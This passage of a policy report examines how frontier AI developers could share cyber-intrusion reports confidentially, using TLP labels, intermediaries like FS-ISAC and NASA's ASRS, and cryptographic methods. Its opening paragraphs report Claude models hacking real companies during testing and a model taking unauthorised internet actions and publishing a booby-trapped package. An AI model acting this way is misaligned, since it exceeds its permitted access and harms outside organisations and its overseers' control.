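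Anthropic used the report to explain how its case differed from OpenAI's. It said that it had found the incidents by searching its own records, that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and that its newest model had stopped after realising that its target was real. Commentators paid more attention to the similarities. Willison (2026) called the incidents "something of a pattern", though less impressive than OpenAI's. Nolan's *Fortune* article, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026), introduced Anthropic as the second major AI lab that month to disclose such an event. Almost three months later, ABC News's article on the prospectus still linked to its story about the incidents.

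The early report was also incomplete. Anthropic later explained that its first search had missed some transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, it found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The earliest incident it had disclosed in July was from April. On 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. The same model had published the booby-trapped package. If Anthropic had waited another week, its report might have looked like a response to the institute's.

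### Does early disclosure lower the cost?

Neither company suffered obvious lasting harm, and Anthropic later completed a record share sale. But companies choose which incidents to disclose, and may choose the ones that make them look best. By the time Anthropic published, Irregular and at least two of the affected organisations already knew, so the story might well have come out anyway.

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that US companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for the withheld ones. The researchers attribute the gap largely to companies withholding the more severe attacks, and estimate that managers disclose once investors already see about a 40% chance that an attack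 has happened.

If the whole gap were a penalty for concealment, a company would lose 0.7% by disclosing an attack and 3.6% if it were caught hiding one. Silence would cost less on average only if the chance of exposure were below 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6). If the gap came entirely from severity, a bad attack would cost 3.6% whoever revealed it, and silence would always cost less on average because the attack might never come out. Both concealment and severity probably contribute to the gap.

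Experiments can separate the two explanations because the researcher decides who breaks the news. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen had people read about an organisation's crisis. Readers found the organisation more credible when it had revealed the crisis itself, and those who found it credible thought the crisis less severe. This suggests that early disclosure itself does some good, but the readers had no money at stake and weren't choosing a supplier.

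An AI developer would be unwise to assume that an attack will stay secret if it says nothing. Its staff may talk, as people did about the OpenAI intrusion, and its cloud provider may have seen the attack. If the attack was modest, admitting it usually does the developer less harm than having it exposed. The other five developers would most need to hear about the theft of its best model, but the share-price evidence gives the developer no clear reason to disclose such a theft before anyone else does.

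## The Traffic Light Protocol and other rules on passing information on

A break-in can cost the victim far more once its name leaves the group, so a victim that reports to five rivals will care whom they may tell. Security teams in many industries settle this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that a sender attaches to a document, an email or a remark in a meeting. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. Response teams had used TLP for nearly two decades when FIRST released version 2.0 in August 2022, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022). (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

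The Frontier Model Forum says it has designed its own "information-sharing protocols and policies". It hasn't published them or said whether they include TLP.

### The labels in version 2.0

The standard itself, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four labels, one of which comes in a stricter variant.

| Label | Who may receive the information | When a source might use it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who were given it; in a meeting, the people present | Acting on it carries a significant risk to someone's privacy, reputation or operations |
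| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, but nobody outside the organisation should have it |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | Recipients need help to act on it, but it could do harm if it spread further |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, though not through public channels | The wider community would benefit from knowing |
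| CLEAR | Anyone | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

"Clients" are people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, so a company that only pays for a chatbot probably isn't one. A "community" is a group with common goals and informal trust. If the source doesn't define the community, recipients should assume it means everyone who works in cyber defence, so a GREEN report from one of six firms could reach thousands of analysts.

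FIRST's definition of "organisation" can include all the members of an information-sharing body, so an FMF member could argue that AMBER+STRICT lets it pass a report to the other five members. Under CISA's narrower reading, even the managers of a sharing group need the sender's permission before they give AMBER+STRICT information to its members.

The source chooses the TLP label and can add restrictions. A recipient needs the source's explicit permission to share more widely than the label allows. The source holds these rights even when another company is the victim. If Amazon reports an intrusion at Anthropic, Amazon chooses the label and can relax it later, and Anthropic has no say under TLP. If the source is anonymous, recipients don't know whom to ask, so FMF staff would have to relay the request.

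Meetings need extra care because CISA advises listeners to treat unlabelled speech as CLEAR. If a victim presents a RED report and then answers a question without repeating the label, listeners could treat the answer as CLEAR. The organisers can prevent this by setting a default label in advance. A forerunner of TLP from Trusted Introducer (2009), a European network of response teams, allowed RED discussion only among people who had signed up to the rules, and guests had to leave the room first.

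### What a label does not control

A TLP label controls only whether a recipient may pass information on. It doesn't stop a recipient from working out who the victim was, or from using that knowledge to set a price. FIRST did not design TLP to cover licensing terms, encryption or how recipients store information.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) isn't legally binding, so a court can order a company to hand over a report marked TLP:RED unless a statute protects it. The US government follows labels on information that companies share voluntarily, but only where this doesn't conflict with law or policy, according to the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024). A label also doesn't physically prevent anyone from forwarding a file.

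### Other rules a group could adopt

The Chatham House Rule works almost the opposite way to RED. Chatham House, the London policy institute that devised the Rule, says participants in a meeting are free to use what they hear but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. This suits a policy debate, where the opinions matter more than who held them. But in a group of six, an analyst could obey the Rule and still repeat enough of an intrusion report to identify the victim. The Rule also protects only the people at the meeting. If Amazon described a break-in at Anthropic and nobody from Anthropic attended, the Rule would protect Amazon's identity but not Anthropic's.

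Enforcement depends on the host. Chatham House has a disciplinary process for members who breach the Rule, but not every organisation that uses it has sanctions, according to ICDS's *The Chatham House Rule*, which reproduces guidance on the Rule.

The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) limits what recipients may do with information. Kamienski (2022), in *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition*, explains that some defensive actions can show attackers that someone has noticed them. For example, if five AI developers blocked the same address on the same evening, the intruder could conclude that the victim had found the address and warned the others.

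France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2022), puts both a TLP and a PAP label on its reports. Under its definitions, recipients may use PAP:RED information only on dedicated investigation systems cut off from their ordinary networks. PAP:AMBER allows them to search their own systems but not to do anything the attacker could see. PAP:GREEN also lets them block the attacker's traffic, and PAP:CLEAR sets no limits. According to ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions*, recipients of PAP:AMBER information may not submit a malicious file to an online analysis service that shares its results. This rule also helps keep the file out of public databases, where a rival could look for clues to the victim's identity. But PAP is designed to keep information from the attacker, so it does not address commercial use.

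A confidentiality contract can cover more than any label. It can restrict how recipients use a report, treat their conclusions as confidential too, and let the victim sue. However, some technology contracts include a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember, and they would easily remember the name of a rival that suffered a break-in. Suing would also be awkward, because the victim would probably have to confirm the break-in in court.

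The FMF's limits on use fill part of the gap that TLP leaves by ruling out commercial uses. The published list doesn't cover who inside a member company may read a report. Members need both kinds of rule, since a salesperson who receives a report legitimately could misuse it, and an engineer with a legitimate use for it could forward it too widely.

### A RED report to six firms

Suppose Anthropic suffered the break-in described in the invented report. An FMF staff member presents the partly redacted version, without Anthropic's name, to two security analysts from each of the six companies. Someone asks how large the stolen files were, and the answer narrows the list of possible victims. By the end of the meeting, the analysts from Amazon and OpenAI have worked out that the victim was Anthropic.

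The table shows whom those analysts may tell about the report, under CISA's reading of the labels. Anthropic, as the source, can permit anything marked "no".

| Audience | RED | AMBER+STRICT | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others who were at the meeting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their own security engineers | No | If they need to know | If they need to know |
| Their own executives | No | If they need to know | If they need to know |
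| Their own sales team | No | No | No |
| Subsidiaries | No | No | If the analysts' company provides their security |
| Customers who receive security services | No | No | If they need to know |
| Their own company's outside suppliers | No | No | No |

The first row matters most for anonymity. CISA says that people who received the same information may discuss it with one another whatever the label. One analyst may know which members use a certain backup tool, and another may know which of them had an outage in March. Even under RED, they can combine what they know and may identify a victim that neither could have identified alone.

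Under RED, OpenAI's analysts can't give the attacker's addresses even to OpenAI's own engineers. The analysts can search the logs themselves, if they have access, or ask Anthropic to release the addresses under a looser label. They could also tell a colleague, without giving a reason, to cancel every sign-in token that never expires. That passes on none of the report, though the colleague may guess that something has happened.

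It is unclear from FIRST's text whether the guess about Anthropic is itself RED. An analyst who tells an executive "Anthropic had a break-in" has clearly passed on part of the report. It is less clear what the analyst has passed on by saying only that this would be a good month to call Anthropic's customers. The FMF's limits on use forbid that remark even if TLP doesn't.

**Under AMBER+STRICT**, the analysts can tell engineers about the addresses, the type of token and the slow copying. They should leave out Anthropic's name, because the engineers don't need it to defend their systems. An executive who has to approve a new backup tool needs to know that a similar tool failed at another developer, but not which developer. The analysts should tell the sales team nothing, because it has no defensive task.

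Amazon's position is harder because its cloud business, a subsidiary, hosts some of Anthropic's computing. Who can receive the report therefore depends partly on whom Amazon sends to the meeting. If its analysts come from an AI team in the parent company, then under CISA's reading they can't send the report to the cloud business without permission. They may still use it to protect that business, for instance by adding the attacker's addresses to a company-wide watch list. If the analysts work in the cloud business, they can tell colleagues there who need to know, some of whom may be able to see sign-ins to Anthropic's account.

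Under AMBER, Amazon can also warn cloud customers whose security it provides, if they need the information. For a sender in a similar position, CISA recommends marking the customers' copies AMBER+STRICT so that the information stays within their organizations. Amazon could leave out Anthropic's name, but if it warned that another AI developer on its cloud had lost part of a model, customers could still narrow the developer down to a few companies.

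A company can pass AMBER information to its clients but not to its suppliers. OpenAI, for example, rents computers from Oracle, which isn't an FMF member, and would need permission to give Oracle the attacker's addresses. CISA's reason is that a supplier could pass the information to its other clients, who could pass it to theirs, until AMBER was no stricter than GREEN. ANSSI, however, lets recipients of its AMBER reports share them with contractors that protect the recipients' systems. It also lets a team within a company share a RED report internally, whereas FIRST limits RED to individuals.

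ANSSI applies these readings only to its own reports, but six companies could easily disagree in the same way. Anthropic could avoid this by adding a sentence to its report. CISA suggests wording that lets recipients share the information with their security suppliers, as long as the suppliers don't use it for other clients.

### Barriers inside a recipient firm

Need-to-know rules are easier to follow if a firm has an information barrier, a set of controls that keeps information in one department from reaching another. Banks use such barriers to stop staff who advise on takeovers from tipping off the bank's traders.

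An FMF member could keep shared reports in a separate store that only a few named people can open. ANSSI recommends such controls for restricted reports, including protected backups and a record of who opened a file, when and why. The member could also bar anyone who has read a report about a rival from working on bids against that rival for, say, six months. Amazon and Google would have to separate readers from the staff who sell cloud services to Anthropic and from those who manage their stakes in Anthropic.

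The cloud security staff are a difficult case, since they may hold evidence the victim needs. One solution is to let requests cross the barrier without explanations. The readers could ask the cloud staff to search every customer's traffic for an address, where contracts allow it, so that the request doesn't point to Anthropic. Amazon's readers could also offer Anthropic help directly, because both companies attended the meeting. Anthropic would then know that Amazon had recognised it.

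Barriers are weakest among senior executives, because the same people usually oversee security, sales and investments. Access records also don't capture conversations, and a victim can't inspect a rival's records unless the agreement between them allows it.

### How well people follow the labels

No published study seems to measure how often recipients break TLP labels or how often sources choose stricter ones than they need. MM-ISAC's *Guide to Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, written for mining companies, warns that overly strict labels stifle sharing and advises sources to choose the least restrictive label they can. REN-ISAC (2023), which serves universities and research networks, labels everything AMBER by default, except on one mailing list where the default is RED. A strict default prevents careless disclosure, but it also restricts harmless information until someone relabels it.

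Membership rules can give labels more force. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's information-sharing body, has written TLP into its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, so members have agreed to follow it as a condition of taking part.

The best-documented breach involved an FBI alert about attacks on US election systems, *Targeting Activity Against State Board of Election Systems* (2016). The FBI labelled it AMBER on 18 August and added that no part of it should be released to the media or the public. The alert listed eight IP addresses linked to the attacker, which the FBI told recipients not to contact, much as a PAP label would. It didn't name the two states involved.

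Eleven days later, Yahoo News reported on the alert, and other people posted it online, according to the Associated Press' *FBI warns of possible state election system hacks*. The same day, an unnamed US official identified the states as Illinois and Arizona in a Reuters story, which Fortune carried as *The FBI Just Found Security Breaches in Voter Databases in These 2 States* (2016). The FBI's details might have exposed Illinois anyway, because the alert dated most of the data theft to mid-July, and later that month Illinois had shut down its voter registration system for ten days. The victim was one of fifty states, a much larger anonymity set than any FMF member has.

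A second AMBER report, from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, leaked in 2017. It concerned hackers targeting energy companies. CyberScoop's *DHS: Nuclear plant hacks show ‘no indication’ of threat to public safety* recounts that the *New York Times* obtained the report and named Wolf Creek, a Kansas nuclear plant operator, as a target. The newspaper also misunderstood the label, describing an "urgent amber warning, the second-highest rating for the sensitivity of the threat" in a passage quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2017). A note from the law firm King & Spalding, *Hackers target U.S. power plants*, likewise treated amber as a level of urgency.

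These cases show that labels can fail, but not how often, because the public doesn't hear about the reports that stay private. Both documents were also meant for a much wider audience than five companies, and the leaks may not have come from intended recipients.

Analysts also share information informally. In a survey of threat-intelligence staff, *CTI Networking Report 2024* (Chi, 2024), one respondent credited trust between peers for a tip-off that a supplier and its connection into the respondent's own network had been compromised. The tip was clearly useful, but it may or may not have broken a label's limits on sharing.

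### What labels can do once rivals know the victim

TLP can reduce the number of people who know the victim's name. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If ten people know, two at each of the other five members, the chance that the name gets out is about 1%. With 100 people it is about 10%, and with 500 about 39%. If a leak costs the victim $4.5 billion, as in the earlier example, the expected loss is about $45 million with ten people, $430 million with 100 and $1.8 billion with 500.

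Even $45 million is far more than the $3 million benefit assumed in that example, so a RED label is unlikely to persuade a victim to send a report that would identify it. If the other members already know who the victim is, perhaps because of an outage or a rumour, it gains little from leaving out details to stay anonymous. It mainly needs the new details to stay inside the group, which is what TLP is for.

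The victim can also use several labels in one report, since CISA's guide allows senders to mark where each begins and ends. The attacker's addresses and the malware fingerprint could be GREEN. The stolen token, the backup account and the slow copying could be AMBER+STRICT, so that engineers at the other members can check their own systems. The victim's name, the unreleased model and an account of who ignored which alarm could be RED. Hundreds of engineers could then act on the report, while only the ten analysts would receive the embarrassing parts. The victim would still have to trust those ten, because TLP gives it no remedy against a leak except to stop sharing information with them.

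## Trusted intermediaries and cryptographic substitutes

With labels, the victim depends on ten analysts at rival companies. The victim could instead send its report to an intermediary, a body outside government that receives members' reports and passes them on in altered or pooled form. The intermediary's staff would know who the victim was, but the rivals would see only what the staff sent them.

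A victim can delete its own name without help, so an intermediary is worth using only if it can do more than that. Its main advantage is that it hears from all six members and from organisations outside the group.

### What an intermediary can change

Removing the victim's name from the invented report achieves the least, because the text still mentions the stolen token, the Quillstone backup account and the slow copying of a 2 TB model, which are clues to the victim's identity.

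An intermediary can judge better than the victim how general to make the details. The victim doesn't know which rivals use Quillstone, so it can't tell whether including the name would leave five possible victims or one. If every member gave the intermediary a confidential list of its suppliers, staff could check. When all six use Quillstone, the name can stay in. When only one other member does, staff can send everyone general advice about backup tools and privately tell that member to check Quillstone first. That member may guess why, but the other four get no clue to who the victim is.

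Staff can also hold reports back and release several together, so that nobody can connect a report with a company's outage the week before. This works badly in a small group. Suppose each company has two reportable intrusions a year. Six companies then produce one report a month, and a batch of five takes five months to fill, by which time the attacker has probably moved to new addresses. With 5,000 companies, the same batch fills in under five hours. An intermediary for six companies could send the attacker's addresses immediately and delay only the account of what went wrong.

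Merging the report with outside sources works much better, at least for addresses. If staff add the victim's two addresses to a weekly list of 200 others from security vendors and government agencies, recipients can't tell that any FMF member had a break-in. But merging can't disguise the account of the slow copying, because few organisations outside the group have a 2 TB model to steal.

The option that reveals the least is an unexplained search request, such as "look for 203.0.113.47 in your March logs". Staff should send it to all six members, including the victim, because the others could identify the victim if they learned it had been left out. If staff also regularly send requests that originate outside the group, a request no longer implies that a member was attacked. Recipients can find the intruder or block the address, but they don't learn that they should cancel tokens that never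 expire. A member that finds a match also has to tell the intermediary about its own break-in if it wants help.

### Anonymous submission at FS-ISAC

FS-ISAC, the financial industry's sharing body, has roughly 5,000 member firms and has used anonymous submission for years. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, a member can submit a report through an app, by email or directly to the organisation's analysts. Software checks that the sender is a member, extracts the indicators of compromise and compares them with other data. Analysts assess the submission, and the alert goes out without the sender's name unless the sender has explicitly agreed to be named.

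The check on the sender matters because recipients may not trust an anonymous report. The ISAO Standards Organization's *Breakout Session The What* (2016) reports that participants at a workshop that year on setting up new sharing groups asked how they could trust information from an anonymous source. At FS-ISAC, the source is anonymous to other members but not to the staff, who can vouch that a real bank sent the report.

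Other rules limit where a report can go. Staff and contractors must sign confidentiality agreements. FS-ISAC shares nothing with government partners without the originator's permission, and never tells them which member a report came from. Regulators can't use the members' channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting the regulator's own systems. Security vendors can't access the app that carries the alerts. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum for central banks and regulators, where its *CERES Operating Rules* also allow anonymous submission.

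The rules don't require the remaining details to fit a minimum number of firms. This hardly matters with 5,000 members, but with six the same procedure would give very little protection.

FS-ISAC staff name outside sources in alerts when they can, but don't name members, so a recipient can infer that an alert with no named source probably came from a member. This reveals almost nothing among thousands of banks, but among six AI developers it would undo the benefit of merging members' reports with outside data. An FMF intermediary would therefore have to omit the source from every alert.

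### How NASA handles reports from pilots

US aviation adopted confidential reporting after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport, and the plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The United pilots told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines.

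NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. NASA is a government agency, but it doesn't license or punish pilots, so it can act as an intermediary between them and the FAA, which does both. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year. They come from individual pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

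Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. If several people report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. They then cut off the strip with the reporter's name and address, return it to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. NASA (2017) states that de-identification covers companies as well as people. According to AOPA, the private pilots' association, only about 7% of reports appear in the online database, so outsiders never see most of them.

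Reporters also get some protection from penalties. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence, provided it has found no other violation by the pilot in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

That exclusion limits what ASRS can teach AI developers. Its record shows that people will report mistakes that ended well, which are like failed attacks and near misses in security, but the theft of a frontier model is closer to a crash. Each person ASRS protects is also one among hundreds of thousands, and a pilot who reports a confusing runway sign has little to fear from a rival pilot.

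Destroying the original record is still worth copying in part. An intermediary that has destroyed a record can't hand it to a court, but it also can't go back to the source with questions, which investigating an intrusion often requires. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence only after days of further investigation. An FMF intermediary could keep the victim's name until the investigation closed and then destroy it, so that a court could order its disclosure for weeks instead of years.

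### How airlines pool their data through ASIAS

A second aviation system, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), is the closer comparison because it protects companies. It began in 2007, and the FAA chose MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, to hold the airlines' data. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) reports that participation grew from 11 airlines at the start to 44 by 2013. By January 2013, the system had more than 136,000 reports from airline staff and recordings from over 9 million flights. About fifteen years after the launch, McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* put the number at 46 airlines, accounting for over 99% of US airline operations. By then, the FAA was planning to modernise and move the system.

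Airlines remove the names of crew and company before they send any data. A board of government and industry representatives must approve each analysis. An airline can view its own data and compare it with combined figures from similar airlines, but it can't look up a named competitor's data. MITRE must therefore have some way to tell which airline supplied which data, even without the names.

The comparison with "similar airlines" would fail in a group of six. If Amazon compared its record with the average for FMF members that run large public clouds, it could subtract its own figures and be left with the average for just Google and Microsoft.

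ASIAS is good at finding persistent problems. One study examined false or overcautious terrain warnings in Northern California, and analysts used the findings to identify other places with the same problem. But the FAA had completed only seven such studies by January 2013, and an AI developer with an intruder in its systems needs an answer within hours.

Keeping airlines' confidence in the system also has a drawback, because the FAA doesn't let its safety inspectors use the confidential data. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS, 74% told auditors that national trends would improve their work, but DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that they still had no access to those trends. An FAA official quoted by The Washington Times (2013) said the airlines would not hand over their data without the secrecy.

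Even a large pool of data doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot a hazard. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the failings. It does not blame de-identification, but restricting who can use data leaves fewer people to look for patterns in it.

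### Where an intermediary is weak

An intermediary limits what a victim's five rivals learn about it, but concentrates the risk in a handful of staff who see the reports from all six companies. A staff member could leak a report or take a job with one of the companies. In 2018 someone tricked an FS-ISAC employee into giving up a password, then used the employee's email account to send fraudulent messages to members. An intermediary for AI developers would be a more attractive target than FS-ISAC, because its files would describe unfixed weaknesses at the six companies whose models thieves most want.

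Confidential information can also be exposed by a subpoena. Under FS-ISAC's rules, anyone who receives a subpoena for such information must, where the law permits, make reasonable efforts to warn FS-ISAC first, so that it and the affected firms can ask a judge for protection. The judge may still order disclosure. Legal protection for reports sent to the government is a separate matter.

An intermediary's source of funding need not destroy its independence. The FAA pays for most of ASRS, although it is the agency pilots would least like to read their reports. To protect the program's independence, NASA itself pays for the director (NASA, 2016). The FMF's members could do something similar by paying their fees years in advance and giving up the power to dismiss the people who handle reports.

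### Who could do the job for AI developers

FMF staff are the obvious choice of trusted intermediary, since they already maintain the channel and work under an agreement that all six members have signed. But the members' representatives run the FMF, so staff would have to hide reports from their own board. Staff also have few outside reports to mix in with those from members.

Security vendors such as CrowdStrike have plenty of outside data because they watch the networks of thousands of customers. They could add addresses supplied by an AI developer to their usual warnings without anyone noticing. But their interests are commercial, and FMF members are potential customers. Some vendors also belong to members. Google owns Mandiant, one of the best-known firms that companies call after a break-in, and Microsoft has a large security business. Vendors can also change hands. Splunk bought TruSTAR,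 the anonymous reporting platform that the Justice Department had approved, and Cisco later bought Splunk.

The Nvidia-backed Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a newer candidate, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters, none of which is an FMF member. SAFE would confidentially collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, look for safeguards that keep failing and publish advice. It would be governed independently, and no single vendor would control its findings. The Linux Foundation cites ASRS as a model.

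The proposal's resemblance to ASRS may be limited. ASRS is voluntary and NASA destroys the original reports, whereas participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Detailed records help investigators, but a plaintiff's lawyer would want them too. Notifying affected organisations is also the right thing to do, but an organisation that learns an AI agent broke into its systems will want to know whose agent it was.

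SAFE looks best suited to near misses by agents, which many companies have. A security executive quoted by Muncaster expected these reports to be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. The alliance has more than 120 organisations, which would give some anonymity to a company reporting a near miss but much less to a developer that had lost the weights of a frontier model. As of August, SAFE was a draft open for comment, so members couldn't yet submit reports.

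### Comparing indicators without showing them

Cryptography can reduce the trust that companies must place in an intermediary. Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest of either list. They could use it to compare attackers' addresses or the accounts they suspect of distillation.

Exchanging fingerprints of the addresses instead would not be enough. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the common type, so a rival could compute the fingerprint of every one and look up the matches. A standard form of private set intersection avoids this with secret numbers:

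1. Both companies turn each address into a number by the same public method.
2. Each picks a secret exponent, raises its numbers to that power and keeps only the remainders after dividing by an agreed prime number.
3. They swap the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
4. An address on both lists has now gone through both exponents, and the order makes no difference, so it gives the same final number on both sides.

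In a small example with the prime 23, Company A has the numbers 4 and 9 and the secret exponent 3. It raises each number to that exponent modulo 23 and sends the results, 18 and 16, to Company B. B does the same to these with its own secret exponent, 5, and gets 3 and 6. B's own numbers are 9 and 13, which it sends as 8 and 4, and A turns these into 6 and 18. Both lists now contain a 6, and if B returns A's results in their original order, A can see that the match is its 9. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither company could work backwards to the other's remaining entries.

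A dishonest company can still fill its list with guesses to see which ones match, so the two sides need to limit the length of the lists. The method also doesn't help a company the attacker hasn't reached yet, because that company has no matching entry and so never learns which address to block.

A comparison between two companies also gives neither of them anonymity. If A's list contains only addresses from confirmed break-ins, B learns from a match that A was a victim. Versions of the comparison for six companies can show that an address appears on at least two lists without revealing which ones. A company that recognises the address then knows that at least one of the other five has also seen it. This provides about as much anonymity as a short, careful report would have.

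### Adding up secrets

Secure multiparty computation covers a wider range of calculations. Participants jointly compute a result from their private data and reveal nothing about the data "besides what can be inferred from the output", as *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) defines it. In a group of six, much about the data can be inferred from the output.

Suppose six companies, A to F, want to know how many break-ins they had in total last quarter. A had two, C had one and the others had none. A splits its 2 into six random-looking numbers, 417, 88, 903, 260, 731 and 603. These add up to 3,002, and everyone has agreed to ignore the thousands, which leaves 2. A keeps one number and sends one to each of the others. The other five split and share their counts in the same way. Each company then adds up the six numbers it holds and announces the result. The announced results add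 up to 3, again ignoring the thousands, and no single number reveals anyone's count.

The method has worked perfectly, but each company can subtract its own count from the total.

| Company | Own break-ins | Break-ins elsewhere | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Exactly one of the other five had a single break-in |
| C | 1 | 2 | One or two of the other five were victims |
| B, D, E or F | 0 | 3 | Between one and three of the other five were victims |

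If B, D, E and F tell one another that they had none, they know that A and C had all three between them. If A then drops out and the others repeat the sum for the same quarter, the total falls from 3 to 1, which reveals that A had two.

Researchers at MIT have tried this kind of calculation with real companies. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes their system, Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (SCRAM). The system uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers it can't read. Each company encrypts its answers, and a central server adds them up. The result is still encrypted, and each participant must separately unlock it, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*.

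Six firms contributed data on their defences, incidents and losses to the 2020 trial. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues later used SCRAM with 25 large firms from one sharing group (*Mind the Gap*). The output included the number of incidents, their total cost, how often each of 22 security controls failed and how much those failures cost.

If six AI developers ran the same calculation after a quarter in which only one of them had a break-in, the totals would all describe that break-in, including its cost and which controls failed.

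Magrefty's (2024) MIT thesis uses linear programming to show that SCRAM's outputs reveal sensitive information about individual participants. The method can find the range of individual answers consistent with the published totals. Reynolds and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that companies can contribute to such a calculation without any risk of revealing embarrassing data. For example, if six companies rate a control from 0 to 3 and the total is 17, five have implemented it fully and one has not. A company that scored 3 then knows that one of the other five has a gap.

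The usual remedy is to add random errors. In randomised response, for example, each company secretly tosses a coin. On heads it truthfully answers whether it had a break-in, and on tails it tosses again and lets the second toss decide its answer. With 5,000 companies the errors largely cancel out. With six, the expected number of yes answers is 1.5 if nobody had a break-in and 2 if one company did, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 1, so the method protects the victim but makes the count nearly worthless. Magrefty also finds existing remedies inadequate for small groups and proposes new ones, including a randomised method for whole numbers and another that groups similar values. These may improve the balance between privacy and accuracy, but nobody appears to have tested them on a group of AI developers.

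Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* notes that one firm in the first SCRAM trial entered its data in the wrong format. The later study added an automatic check before upload, but such a check can't detect whether a company has left out its worst incident.

### Hiding the sender

Members can use totals to plan next year's security budget, but not to warn each other about a particular intruder. For that, a victim needs to send a message that the other members can read without learning who sent it. In 1988, the cryptographer David Chaum described a way to do this, using a story about diners who want to know whether one of them has secretly paid the bill.

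In a group of six, every pair of members tosses a coin that only those two can see, which makes 15 coins. Each member counts the heads among its own five coins and announces "odd" or "even". Each head is counted twice, so if everyone tells the truth, the number of "odd" announcements is even. A member sends a 1 by announcing the opposite of the truth, which makes that number odd, and sends a 0 by telling the truth. Computers can repeat this for every binary digit of a report. Even if the other four members pool their coins, they can't tell which of the remaining two sent the message, because those two share a coin that nobody else has seen.

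All six must take part on a regular schedule, or the timing would reveal the sender. If two members send at once, they garble each other's messages, and one hostile member can block the channel by announcing at random.

Ring signatures, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced in 2001, let a recipient check that an anonymous message came from a member of a group. Each member has a public key, which everyone knows, and a matching private key. To sign a report in a group of six, the sender chooses random values for the other five members and runs them through those members' public keys. This builds a chain of calculations with one gap, which the sender can close only by using its own private key. Anyone with the six public keys can confirm that the chain is complete, but cannot tell which member closed the gap.

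A ring signature could therefore replace FS-ISAC's check that a report comes from a real member, without staff learning which member sent it. The signature doesn't hide the email account or network connection used to send the report, so the sender also needs an anonymous channel such as Chaum's. If the report is false, nobody can hold the sender to account.

These techniques hide who sent a message or what each company put into a calculation, but not what the message or the result reveals. If the victim sent the full version of the invented report through Chaum's channel with a valid ring signature, its rivals would still know whose model storage it was from the mentions of Orrin-3 chips, Quillstone and an outage on 19 March. A human editor could have warned the victim to take those details out.

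The victim could use both by sending a ring-signed report through an anonymous channel to FMF staff, who would edit it before passing it on. The staff would then have no record of the sender's name that a court could demand or a thief could steal. But anyone skilled enough to remove the identifying clues from the report would probably work out who had sent it.

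## Government hubs and the legal protection they offer

A government hub is a public body that collects threat reports from companies and distributes them. Its staff learn who the victim was, just as FMF staff would, but they can also draw on classified intelligence and reports from other industries. Congress can give legal protection to the companies that report.

Government intelligence can correct a victim's guess about its attacker. In 2023 OpenAI concluded on its own that the intruder in its messaging systems had no ties to a foreign government. An agency that knew the same intruder from other cases could have told OpenAI whether it was right. The U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* requires the heads of US intelligence, homeland security, defence and justice to set procedures for promptly sharing classified threat indicators.

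A government hub can use reports from other industries to hide where a warning came from. If an AI developer and a power company both report the same attacker's address, the hub can truthfully circulate it as an address used against the power industry. As with an intermediary, this works for addresses but not for an account of how someone copied model weights.

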